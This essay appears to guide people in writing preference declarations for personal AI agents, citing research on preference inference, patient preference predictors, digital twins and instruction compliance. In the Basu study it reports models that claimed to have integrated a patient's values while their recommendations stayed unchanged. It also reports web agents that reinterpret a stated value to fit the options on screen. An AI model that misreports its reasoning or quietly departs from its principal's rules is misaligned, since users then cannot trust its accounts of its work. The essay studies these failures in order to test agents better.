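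An underconfident agent does less damage than an overconfident one because a needless question can waste at most $5, the cost of the interruption. If the agent believes it is right only 60% of the time, it asks about the $20 decision, which it should have made alone. Asking costs $5 and avoids an expected loss of $4, so it wastes $1. An agent that is certain it is right never asks, however large the possible loss.

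### Agents that miss the gap

A careful agent would notice when its principal's stated preferences don't settle a decision. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice this. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B rankings of items and asked questions, only some of which the rankings could answer. The models were much less accurate when the correct response was that the answer couldn't be determined, and in several settings they almost never gave that response.

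The translator might rank four features of a hotel room in this order: quiet, a desk, breakfast and late checkout. If one room has quiet and late checkout, and another has a desk and breakfast, her ranking doesn't determine which she would prefer, because the first has both her favourite feature and her least favourite. In comparisons like this, all four models nearly always picked the option with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other option contained twenty. They rarely mentioned this assumption. An agent with this habit could treat the ranking on her travel page as absolute and fail to detect a reason to ask her.

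Hosseini and colleagues also tried telling the models that a question might have no answer. Adding "if known" to the question helped on some tasks, and including "not enough information" among several possible answers helped more. But on a task that required tracing a chain of comparisons between two items, including that option led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose it even when the chain existed. On the same task, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared the items incomparable. A general instruction to ask when unsure may therefore produce needless questions as well as useful ones. The rankings in these tests often had fifty or more items, and most were given as structured data, so error rates on a one-page declaration could be quite different.

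*ACCORD* tests whole tasks, with 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. Its users' preferences behave in four ways:

- **Unstated and firm:** the user needs a certain shoe size but mentions it only if the agent asks.
- **Unstated and flexible:** the user would like a product to be free of genetically modified ingredients but would accept one that isn't.
- **Unachievable:** the user wants strawberry flavour, which is out of stock, and will settle for vanilla once the agent says so.
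- **Triggered:** the user has never thought about carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, and wants them after the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

GPT-5.1 played the users, following rules about when to reveal each preference. The agents were Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29.1% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. This standard is strict because the shopping scenarios had about five preferences each and the travel scenarios about eleven. An agent that met each preference independently 80% of the time would satisfy them all in only 33% of the shopping scenarios and 9% of the travel ones.

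The scores for each kind of preference are more informative. A score of 1 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always satisfied the preference in the tasks it completed:

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score well partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. Triggered preferences were the hardest in shopping because a direct question cannot bring out something the user hasn't thought of yet. Newer models showed a similar weakness in Saracay and colleagues' shopping test. *ACCORD*'s simulated users may exaggerate this weakness, since they reveal a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the exact feature. A real shopper might bring it up after the agent mentions something close.

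A second version of the prompt made the models state before every step whether they had an unresolved doubt to raise with the user. This did not reliably help. Llama asked so many questions in the travel scenarios that it ran out of turns, and its completion rate fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent an average of 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5, but it satisfied every preference in 19% of tasks, down from 21%. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher, but a writer has no reason to assume that telling an agent to "think about whether you are unsure" will be enough.

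The translator can deal with much of this in advance. Her page can say which requirements are firm and which are flexible, and name a fallback, as she did when she told the agent to buy neither speaker. For preferences she hasn't formed yet, she can tell the agent what to report: "Before you spend more than €100, tell me how the two best options differ in ways I haven't mentioned." *ACCORD* did not test instructions like this, but its triggered preferences depend on the kind of information she is requesting.

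Where a mistake would do serious harm, she should base the asking rule on the type of action, not the agent's confidence. "Ask before you tell a client anything about my health" requires no estimate of *p*. For smaller decisions, she can correct the estimate with her own test scenarios. If the agent claims 95% confidence in 20 of them and gets 16 right, it should use 0.8 for *p*. That figure is rough, because with only 20 cases the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If an interruption costs her $5, the break-even loss could be anywhere from $12 to about $60.

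### How strictly to follow the text

Even a clear rule can produce a result its author would reject. *Leeway* is the freedom a principal gives an agent or surrogate to depart from the written text, and people differ widely in how much they want to give. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway they would give if overriding their directive were in their best interests. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 31% would give complete leeway, and the other 30% were in between.

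In *Micromanaging Death* (2005), Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues studied 337 outpatients aged 65 and over and the surrogates they had chosen. Only 9% thought a surrogate should have no leeway, far fewer than among the dialysis patients. Perhaps people who live with a demanding treatment have firmer views about it, though the two studies also asked different questions. Half of the patients who wanted a directive preferred one with only general values or goals. Surrogates often misunderstood how much leeway the patients meant to give them, and on average underestimated it. If chosen relatives get this wrong, an agent is unlikely to infer it from the tone of a written declaration.

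Patients split almost evenly when an advance directive asked whether their living will or their surrogate should take priority if the two disagreed. In *Patient perspectives on the authority of advance directives in times of conflict*, by Potter, Reis and colleagues, 69 of 143 patients chose the living will and 74 chose the surrogate. Kusterbeck reports that some patients chose the living will because they feared that emotion would sway their relatives, or wanted to spare them the decision. Some chose the surrogate because they expected situations that the document did not cover. One patient trusted her surrogate with other medical decisions but wanted the document to be final at the end of life.

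People who refuse something may still allow a surrogate to accept it for them. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* asked people whether they would join a medical study and whether a surrogate could later depart from their answer. Some refused but still gave leeway, because the treatment might be safer by then. Others saw any leeway as a violation of their right to decide for themselves. A declaration therefore has to state separately how strong a preference is and how much leeway the agent has to depart from it.

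Some advance directives specify how much discretion the surrogate has. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* cites the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, which offers guidance without limiting the surrogate's authority. *Advance Directives*, an article for family doctors, advises them to record how strictly each patient wants the written choices followed.

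An agent with leeway also needs a test for when it may legitimately depart from a rule. Potter told Kusterbeck that when a family wants to override a directive, ethicists should establish whether the wish is the patient's or the family's. In one case, a man's living will requested tube feeding, but he later developed advanced dementia and pulled out three feeding tubes. His wife explained that he had meant tube feeding for a short period after surgery, and elsewhere in the document he had refused to have his life artificially sustained. The hospital accepted her decision to stop the feeding. An agent that departs from a rule should likewise have to cite the sentence in the declaration that justifies doing so. If it can't, it may only be following its default tendency.

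Because an agent can usually ask its principal, leeway matters most for small decisions that aren't worth a question and for urgent ones when the principal is out of reach. The translator can set it for each rule:

> Never accept work after 18:00 on weekdays, whatever it pays. If you think an offer might justify an exception, ask me. If I don't answer in time, propose daytime hours or ask the client for another day. If they refuse both, decline politely. Prefer the train for journeys under six hours, but treat this only as a guide. If it would make me miss an evening at home, ignore it without asking and tell me afterwards.

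When the new client asks for three evening calls and an answer by noon, the agent now messages her before replying. If she is with another client and doesn't see the message, the agent proposes daytime hours, which keeps the offer open without committing her to any evening calls.

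## Adding evidence from the principal's past words and choices

A small charity asks the translator for a discount. Her page doesn't cover discounts, but her mail shows that she gave three non-profit clients 20–30% off over the past two years. Then in June she wrote to her sister, "I have to stop working for less than I'm worth." The agent could rely on the page alone and ask her, or it could use the old messages to work out what she would probably do.

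The principal's mail, purchases and calendar cover far more decisions than a page of written values can, and she doesn't have to write anything new. But they record what she did, including things she wrote the page to stop doing. If she took evening calls most weeks last year, an agent that learns from her calendar will accept more of them. In medicine, where most patients leave no usable directive, ethicists have proposed three tools that draw on other evidence.

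### Three tools from medicine

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, which would use population statistics to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their attitudes and the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then make the estimate from the answers of people with similar characteristics to the patient. Hospitals could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that holds unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

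Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, using survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models: one with demographic data, one with information probably found in hospital records, and one with more detail about individual preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did. Their accuracy reached 70.6%, close to the 68% reported in the review of human surrogates.

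The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a response to critics who objected that a prediction from group statistics ignores the patient's own reasons. Its designers would fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on one person's emails, posts and medical records until its output resembles that person's writing. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but had not yet finished a prototype.

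*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It searches the same records for passages relevant to the decision and quotes them word for word, with the date, the context and a link to the original. The family and clinicians read the passages and decide.

For the charity's request, the tools might produce the following:

| Tool | Evidence | Output |
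|---|---|---|
| Population predictor | Choices of similar freelancers | A 60% chance that she would agree |
| Personalised predictor | A model fine-tuned on her mail | "Happy to take 20% off!", in her style and without a source |
| Retriever | Her mail | The three discounts and the message to her sister, with dates |

### Marchegiani's dilemma and the case for prediction

Marchegiani argues that the P4 can meet its own two aims only when nobody needs it. Those aims are to predict accurately and to base the prediction on values the patient expressed, since otherwise the P4 has no advantage over population statistics.

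Suppose a car crash has left Alice unconscious, with brain damage. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, she messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 would probably predict correctly that she would refuse life support. But her family could read the message themselves, and they would also see that it was recent and part of a serious conversation. Fine-tuning discards that context, so the P4's prediction is unnecessary and worse evidence of her wishes than the message itself.

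Suppose Alice never wrote about anything related to the decision. The P4 still produces an answer based on patterns in the base model's training data, and it may sound like her. Her family can't tell from the answer whether it reflects something she believed, so it is unhelpful and possibly misleading.

In a third version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this in writing. Recently she confided doubts to a friend, but she still expressed the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears most often, which here is the one Alice had begun to abandon.

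Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, in response to earlier critics, but some of their arguments apply to it too. They compare the P4 with what patients have now, which is either a surrogate who is often wrong or no surrogate at all. They regard the risk that a model falls back on its general training as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. They think experiments are needed to find out how well this works.

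They also argue that a P4 could give reasons for relatives to assess. In their example, it cites an email of 6 June 1990 in which John wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. John added that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition. This example supports Marchegiani's position more than theirs, because the useful part is a dated statement, which a retriever would supply directly. According to Marchegiani, no current method reliably traces a fine-tuned model's output to a particular passage in its training data. The family would have to find the email anyway to check that the model had not invented it.

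### When the evidence is indirect or conflicting

The dilemma is weaker where the records contain hints but no clear statement. For example, Marchegiani's sample output for Alice lists her registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither conclusion follows, because a donor may want every treatment that could save her, and religious people disagree about life support. To sort these items, the retriever has to rely on an assumption about what people who say such things usually want, which is the kind of inference Marchegiani criticises in the P4. The retriever still has the advantage that a relative can see the quotation and reject the inference.

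A prediction can also combine clues that are inconclusive on their own. Suppose the translator's agent starts with even odds that she would give the charity a discount, and assumes that each earlier discount is twice as likely if she is still willing to give them as if she isn't. Three independent discounts multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the message to her sister is four times as likely from someone who would now refuse, it divides the odds by 4, leaving them at 2 to 1 in favor of a discount.

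| Evidence | Odds of a discount | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three discounts | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three discounts and the message | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The same, but one friend had requested all three discounts, so they count as one | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Prediction is more useful than a list of quotations here, because the list leaves this calculation to the reader. But the answer depends on weights that nobody has measured, and three discounts may be only one piece of evidence. A model that favours whatever appears most often is likely to count them as three.

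The translator's agent can usually ask her when the evidence conflicts, whereas in a hospital someone has to decide anyway. If a wrong guess costs $20 and an interruption costs $5, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 75% sure. The discounts alone would put it above 75%, but the message to her sister brings it below, so it should ask. It can include the evidence in its question: "You gave three non-profits a discount, but in June you wrote that you wanted to stop working for less. What should I offer this charity?"

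The agent can do all this without fine-tuning by searching her mail, placing the relevant messages in the model's context beside her page, and having the model predict her choice and cite the messages it used. This keeps the dates and recipients that fine-tuning would lose. The search can miss relevant messages, so a prediction based on a few messages should not be treated as a summary of everything she has written. Neither Marchegiani nor Earp and colleagues tested these designs against each other.

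If a person's past behaviour conflicts with their written declaration, the agent should normally follow the declaration. Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's expressed wishes above wishes that others infer, because an expressed wish is more direct evidence and is also the patient's own decision. Respecting autonomy means respecting that decision as well as predicting preferences correctly. The translator's rule about evenings therefore outranks forty evening calls in her calendar, even if the calendar is a better guide to what she would do next. Earp and colleagues accept a similar point about prediction. They would not want a P4 to copy a patient's refusal of injections if the patient refused only because of a morbid fear of needles.

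### Tests of digital twins

Much of the optimism about personalised prediction comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, in 2024. They gave a language model a two-hour interview with each participant, and the resulting agents reportedly reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered the questions again two weeks later.

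Consistency was 79.5% in the study's current version, so a ratio of 85% means that about 68% of the predictions were right. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, a ratio of about 75%. Both sides of the P4 debate have misused the ratio. Marchegiani cites 84% as the share of preferences the agents inferred correctly. Earp and colleagues describe the ratio accurately, but then suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. The surrogates' 68% is a plain percentage of correct predictions, so the two figures are on different scales, and they also concern different questions.

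In a harder test, Peng and colleagues built *digital twins*, models that each imitate a particular person, using that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences, cognitive skills and other subjects. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and GPT-4.1 predicted their answers. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833.

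| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record made predictions 1.4 points more accurate than the uninformed model's, but not significantly more accurate than predictions from demographics alone. It did more to improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' predictions distinguish between people. If two people answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 and 5 puts them in the right order and predicting 3 for both doesn't, yet every one of those predictions is off by one point. The right order may be enough for a market researcher, but the translator needs her agent to be right about her.

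The twins' answers were closer to those of the uninformed model than to those of the people they imitated. This is the same default lean, and it can affect delegation. The twins considered online ad targeting less intrusive than the people did, so an agent with the same lean might buy the vacuum cleaner that sends pictures to its manufacturer. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. Replacing the full record of about 128,000 characters with a 13,000-character summary made little difference, so more text about a person is not necessarily more useful, even when it is accurate.

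These results look worse than those in the current version of Park and colleagues' study, where an interview and survey answers added 12.4 points. That study used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. Its agents also answered a general survey after reading survey answers from the same person, whereas Peng's twins faced new situations. Personal evidence probably helps most with questions similar to those it already answers.

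Messages that people wrote for other purposes may be harder to use. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer samples did not reliably reduce the error. They did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak, for whom a typical answer is least suitable. When the researchers supplied the personality scores directly, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers. That task was easier because the scores nearly gave away the answers, but the result suggests that the hard part was finding the traits in the posts. These are older models, and current ones may find more.

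Even a correct description of someone's personality may not settle a decision. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of 46 people, most of them in their twenties, concludes that interviews bring out traits but not decision policies. An interview might show that the translator is generous, but her three earlier discounts show who received them and how large they were. An agent that searches her records should therefore look for similar decisions before it looks for clues to her character.

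### Agreement before and after seeing the answer

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* appears to report a much better result. Its researchers built ACPAgent, a prototype that recommends whether a person should receive resuscitation, and tried it in four workshops with 15 people in Singapore. Participants chose activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. ACPAgent used GPT-4o, and each round's answers went into the prompt for the next.

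The study reports 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions. This figure counts how often participants said afterwards that the agent's recommendation matched what they wanted. Participants had also made their own choice before seeing the recommendation, as a good test requires, and the agent matched that choice in only 56 of 75 decisions, or 74.7%. In the other nine decisions counted as agreement, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen.

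The study's table of individual decisions also allows a comparison with simpler predictions:

| Prediction | Matches with participants' first choices |
|---|---|
| ACPAgent, all five scenarios | 56 of 75 (75%) |
| The group's most common answer in each scenario | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| ACPAgent, last four scenarios | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| The participant's own answer in the previous scenario | 43 of 60 (72%) |

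The agent barely beat either alternative. With 15 people, such small differences prove little either way, and the researchers did not test the agent without the participants' preferences, so nobody knows how much those preferences helped. The researchers wanted to learn how people would use such an agent, and the workshops were better suited to that than to measuring accuracy.

The nine reversals could mean the agent's reasoning helped people recognise what they wanted. One participant said it had given her words for what she was feeling. The reversals could also mean people accepted a fluent explanation, and another participant found the agent too agreeable to be much help. These two interpretations are hard to tell apart in a single session, so a measure of tracking should count the first choice.

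### Profiles that agents write themselves

A personal agent that keeps notes on its user already makes inferences from past behaviour. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher describes opening the USER.md file that OpenClaw had been updating and finding a "Strategic decision filter" that the researcher had never dictated. The researcher thought it fitted well and concluded that the agent had worked it out by watching. This is one person's impression, and like the agreement in the ACPAgent workshops, it was formed after reading the agent's version. A flattering or very general description could have produced the same reaction.

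The medical debate suggests a better way to review such notes. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to have a P4 fill in a draft directive while the person can still correct it. The translator's agent could likewise draft entries for her to approve, and quote its evidence as a retriever would:

For example, an agent might infer that its principal offers non-profit clients 20–30% off, and record this as inferred, not approved. It would cite quotes to three clients, from March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, as evidence for the inference, and the principal's June 2026 message to their sister as evidence against it. The agent would also record that it would offer a new charity 20% off.

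She should keep these entries in a separate file from her declaration, so that the agent can't mistake its own guess for her instruction. Before she reads an entry, the agent gives her two or three requests that the entry would affect and records her answers. If she would give the new charity nothing, she finds that out before a plausible sentence about her generosity can influence her. She then reads the entry and approves, corrects or rejects it. An approved entry becomes part of her declaration. The agent should also record any rejection, or it may draw the same conclusion from the same messages again.

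Until she has reviewed an entry, the agent can use it to prepare a question or draft a reply, but not to send an offer. She can also run her test scenarios with and without the approved entries, to see whether the agent does better with them than with only the page she wrote.

Quoting the evidence reduces privacy. Marchegiani concedes that a retriever exposes more than a P4, including what other people wrote in private. If the agent copied the translator's message about an illness into USER.md, it would load that message at the start of every session, even when writing to a client. The file should link to such a message instead of quoting it, and she can exclude some conversations from the search.

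### AI systems as appointed decision-makers

Some proposals would let a system act on its inferences in medicine as well. Lamanna and Byrne described an "autonomy algorithm" that would use health records and social media activity, including likes, to estimate whether a patient would consent to a treatment. Funer and Hempeler report a proposal to give such an algorithm, if it performed well, the authority to decide instead of family members when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* considers chatbots that patients themselves appoint. One is a companion that already has information about the patient, and another has no training on the patient's values. The essay calls for legal clarity about the status of both.

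An appointment would partly answer Funer and Hempeler's objection to inferred wishes, because the patient would have chosen who decides. It would not make the decisions more accurate. A chatbot with no information about the patient's values can only apply its default lean, and the tests of digital twins show that this lean can remain strong even with a long personal record. Earp and colleagues want human surrogates and clinicians to stay responsible for the decision and to use the P4 as one source of evidence.

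The case for appointing a system is strongest for people who have nobody suitable to appoint. Six of the 15 ACPAgent participants could not name a trusted person. One of them said she would prefer the agent to her doctor, who she believed would have to attempt resuscitation. She also said it might be better than relatives who want a patient to live no matter what. For someone in her position, the alternative may be a public guardian who has never met her. But a guardian who read her declaration and the statements a retriever finds would have the same evidence as the system, and a person would still make the final decision.

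## Testing how the agent reads the declaration

A declaration can be accurate and well worded and still have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the agent accepts the new client's three evening calls and notes, "She values evenings with her children, so I agreed to only three." The agent mentions her value, but that doesn't show that the value affected its decision. If it did, the agent would choose differently for someone with a different value. If the agent would have accepted the same three calls for someone who enjoys working at night, it ignored her sentence about evenings.

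*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* found this pattern on copies of shopping, travel and property sites. The researchers gave four web agents a general value, a concrete preference or neither, and analysed 427 completed runs. When agents couldn't see an option that suited the stated value, they sometimes reinterpreted the value to fit the options they could see, for example by treating organic milk as innovative. Discount and bestseller badges also cut their searches short. When given a value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for task type.

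Models also fail to act on their apparent aims in problems with a provably right answer. Hosseini and colleagues asked models to match two groups so that no pair would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Models often appeared to aim for a particular standard of this kind but chose a matching that failed it, even when they only had to pick from a list. *Knowing But Not Doing (2026)* compared the values models endorsed with those they expressed in decisions and found only a weak match, as it did for people. That study concerned the models' own values, but it is another reason to judge an agent by its choices instead of its explanations.

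### Patients' values and models' recommendations

The most direct test so far comes from medicine. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases drawn from the notes of an American care programme. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu presented each case to each model 13 times, once with no stated preferences and once with each of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", for a total of 104 trials. The statements covered six subjects, with two opposite views on each.

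The models recommended a treatment, rated how aggressive it was from 1 (most conservative) to 5, and reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. They reported doing so every time, which is unsurprising because the prompt told them to integrate any stated preferences into their reasoning.

Basu's sensitivity index is the size of the shift from the same model's rating without any stated preferences, divided by 4, the width of the scale. Basu also predicted the direction of the shift for eight of the statements. For example, a patient who accepts more risk should receive a more aggressive recommendation.

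| Model | Rating with no stated preferences | Sensitivity index | Average shift in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

The paper's text describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the possible maximum, but an index of 0.13 to 0.27 means 13% to 27%. The lower figures appear to come from dividing by four twice.

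Even the correct averages understate how responsive the models were. Four of the 12 statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, gave the models no clear reason to recommend more or less aggressive treatment. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, only one point above the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to become more cautious. Their ratings rose by two points when the patient accepted higher risks or wanted to live as long as possible, but changed by half a point at most when the patient wanted safety or comfort. Between them, the two models failed to move in the expected direction five times, and in each case the rating stayed the same.

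The size of a shift in a model's rating shows whether the model responded to the patient's statement, but not whether its recommendation suited the patient. A model's acknowledgement that it used the statement is even weaker evidence. Claude reported that the statement had influenced every recommendation, but four of the 12 statements left its rating unchanged in both cases. The recommended treatment may have changed in ways the rating didn't capture, but no clinician checked for such changes.

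The test used only two cases and one run per combination, and the ratings came from the models themselves. The results therefore don't justify ranking the models or choosing DeepSeek-R1 over Gemini. The gap between constant acknowledgement and uneven movement is a firmer result because it appeared in all four models.

### Six attempts to make the values count

Basu then tried six changes to the procedure with GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case, in another 78 trials. Multiplying the average index by 4 points and 12 statements gives the total movement under each change:

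| Change | Total movement over 12 statements | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 7 points | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 11 points | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change under opposite values | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
| Read examples of how values should shift a recommendation | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
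| Have a second prompt audit the recommendation | 8 points | 4 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default before and after reading the values | 11 points | 5 of 8 |

None of the changes made a statistically significant difference. The audit could not have affected the ratings, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but never passed them back to the model. The audit condition was in effect a second run of the original prompt, so it gives a rough measure of noise. Two of its 13 ratings differed from the first run, even though Basu used the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable. The other changes altered between two and five ratings, so some of the apparent improvements may be noise.

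Scoring options against criteria and reporting a default could still help in a larger test. The result for listing values is a reason not to rely on an obvious remedy, which is to tell the agent, "Before you decide, explain how you considered my values." The translator would get more text about her values, and might trust the agent more, but its decisions would not change.

### What the agent does without a declaration

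Basu's ratings without stated preferences show each model's default lean. This lean differed between models and, for GPT-5.2, between subjects. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 for chest discomfort and 3 for cancer, while Claude gave 2 for both. The translator therefore can't assume that an agent that is cautious with her money will also be cautious with her clients.

Shopping agents also have default preferences. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, agents with no stated value or preference tended towards frugality and conformity, for example by choosing cheap or popular products. That finding comes from only 55 runs with older models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying? (2025)* asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose products for "a typical person". All three penalised advertised products and favoured those the platform endorsed, but the strength of these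 effects varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 gave the most weight to customer ratings. A product's position in the list also affected the models' choices.

Such an agent may suit a thrifty principal before they have written anything. The translator, who pays more for things she can repair, has to overcome the agent's default tendency. She should therefore run her scenarios without the declaration before she edits it, and use her limited space for the decisions the agent gets wrong. Writing "I like good value" would use some of that space to request what the agent probably does anyway.

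She should repeat this run whenever she changes models. If the new model favours durable products, her sentence about repairs will have less effect than before, although the agent may serve her better. If it favours low prices more strongly than the old model did, a sentence that used to be enough may no longer work.

### How much a persona file changes

OpenClaw users can see that its files affect the agent, because the agent's tone changes as soon as they edit SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* measured this effect on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Its 13 agents posted and commented for a week, in about 400 sessions each. One had the default settings, four had different personas in SOUL.md, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md.

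| What varied | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 |
| Model | 96 to 216 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 |

The persona also changed how the agents argued. An agent with a contrarian persona used phrases of disagreement, such as "however" or "I disagree", about 33 times per 100 sentences, compared with 11 times for the default agent.

These effects are large, but they match instructions in the personas. For example, the agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely. For the persona agents, the message that started each session also included an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so the file may have less influence without that reminder.

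Each condition had only one agent, so smaller differences could come from the discussions each agent happened to join. The agent with strict rules and no memory posted in 11 communities, while the agent with the same rules and a memory posted in four. The researchers suggest that memory creates habits, but comparing one agent of each kind isn't enough to establish that.

None of the measures involved a choice between two things someone values. If the translator's agent starts writing in short, warm sentences after she edits its files, she can tell that it loaded the persona, but not whether it would turn down the evening calls.

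### Long files

Software projects use AGENTS.md and similar files to instruct coding agents, and researchers have studied these files far more closely than personal ones. Their tests mostly cover instructions that a program can check, which are an easier case than value statements, which also require judgment.

For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A configuration file told the agent to begin every function, a self-contained block of code, with the same short comment. Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so McMillan could attribute every case of compliance to the instruction.

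In the main tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the length of the file had no detectable effect on compliance, which was 60% with 25 lines, 65% with 100, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500. Moving the instruction from the top of the file to the bottom had no detectable effect either, although the study could have missed a difference of a few points. Compliance was 64% both with and without a second file that prohibited such comments.

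The translator's page is much shorter than 500 lines, so shortening it further is unlikely to make the agent follow it more reliably. The overall rate of compliance is more worrying, because the agent left out a trivial comment about a third of the time. She can't assume that it applies every rule it has loaded.

The average is similar in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions in context files with the code changes that agents later made. The average compliance rate across 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

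Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to check, which puts them at one extreme automatically. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The scripts used to check each instruction may also contribute, since an overly strict script can fail every change and an overly lenient one can pass them all. A language model wrote the scripts, and when a researcher reviewed 94 of them, only 67 tested what the instruction asked for.

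The study also didn't test the agents without the files, so some of the instructions they always followed may describe what they would have done anyway. If the split is real, though, the translator needs to test her page with scenarios for each important sentence, because an overall score of 60% could mean that the agent always follows some sentences and never follows others.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with and without context files. The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, and did more testing and exploring as a result. Files written by a project's developers raised the rate of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, though chance could explain the difference. Files written by a model slightly lowered the rate. Both kinds raised costs, by more than 20% on average for model-written files. An agent can thus follow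 a file's instructions without getting better results, so a test of the translator's page should count the agent's decisions that match hers as well as the rules it obeyed.

### Long sessions

Long sessions seem to be a bigger problem than long files. In McMillan's tests, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that complies 80% of the time would comply about 69% of the time ten functions later. The decline was uneven and depended on the task. The odds fell by 17% per function when the agent built a dashboard but showed no overall decline when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it.

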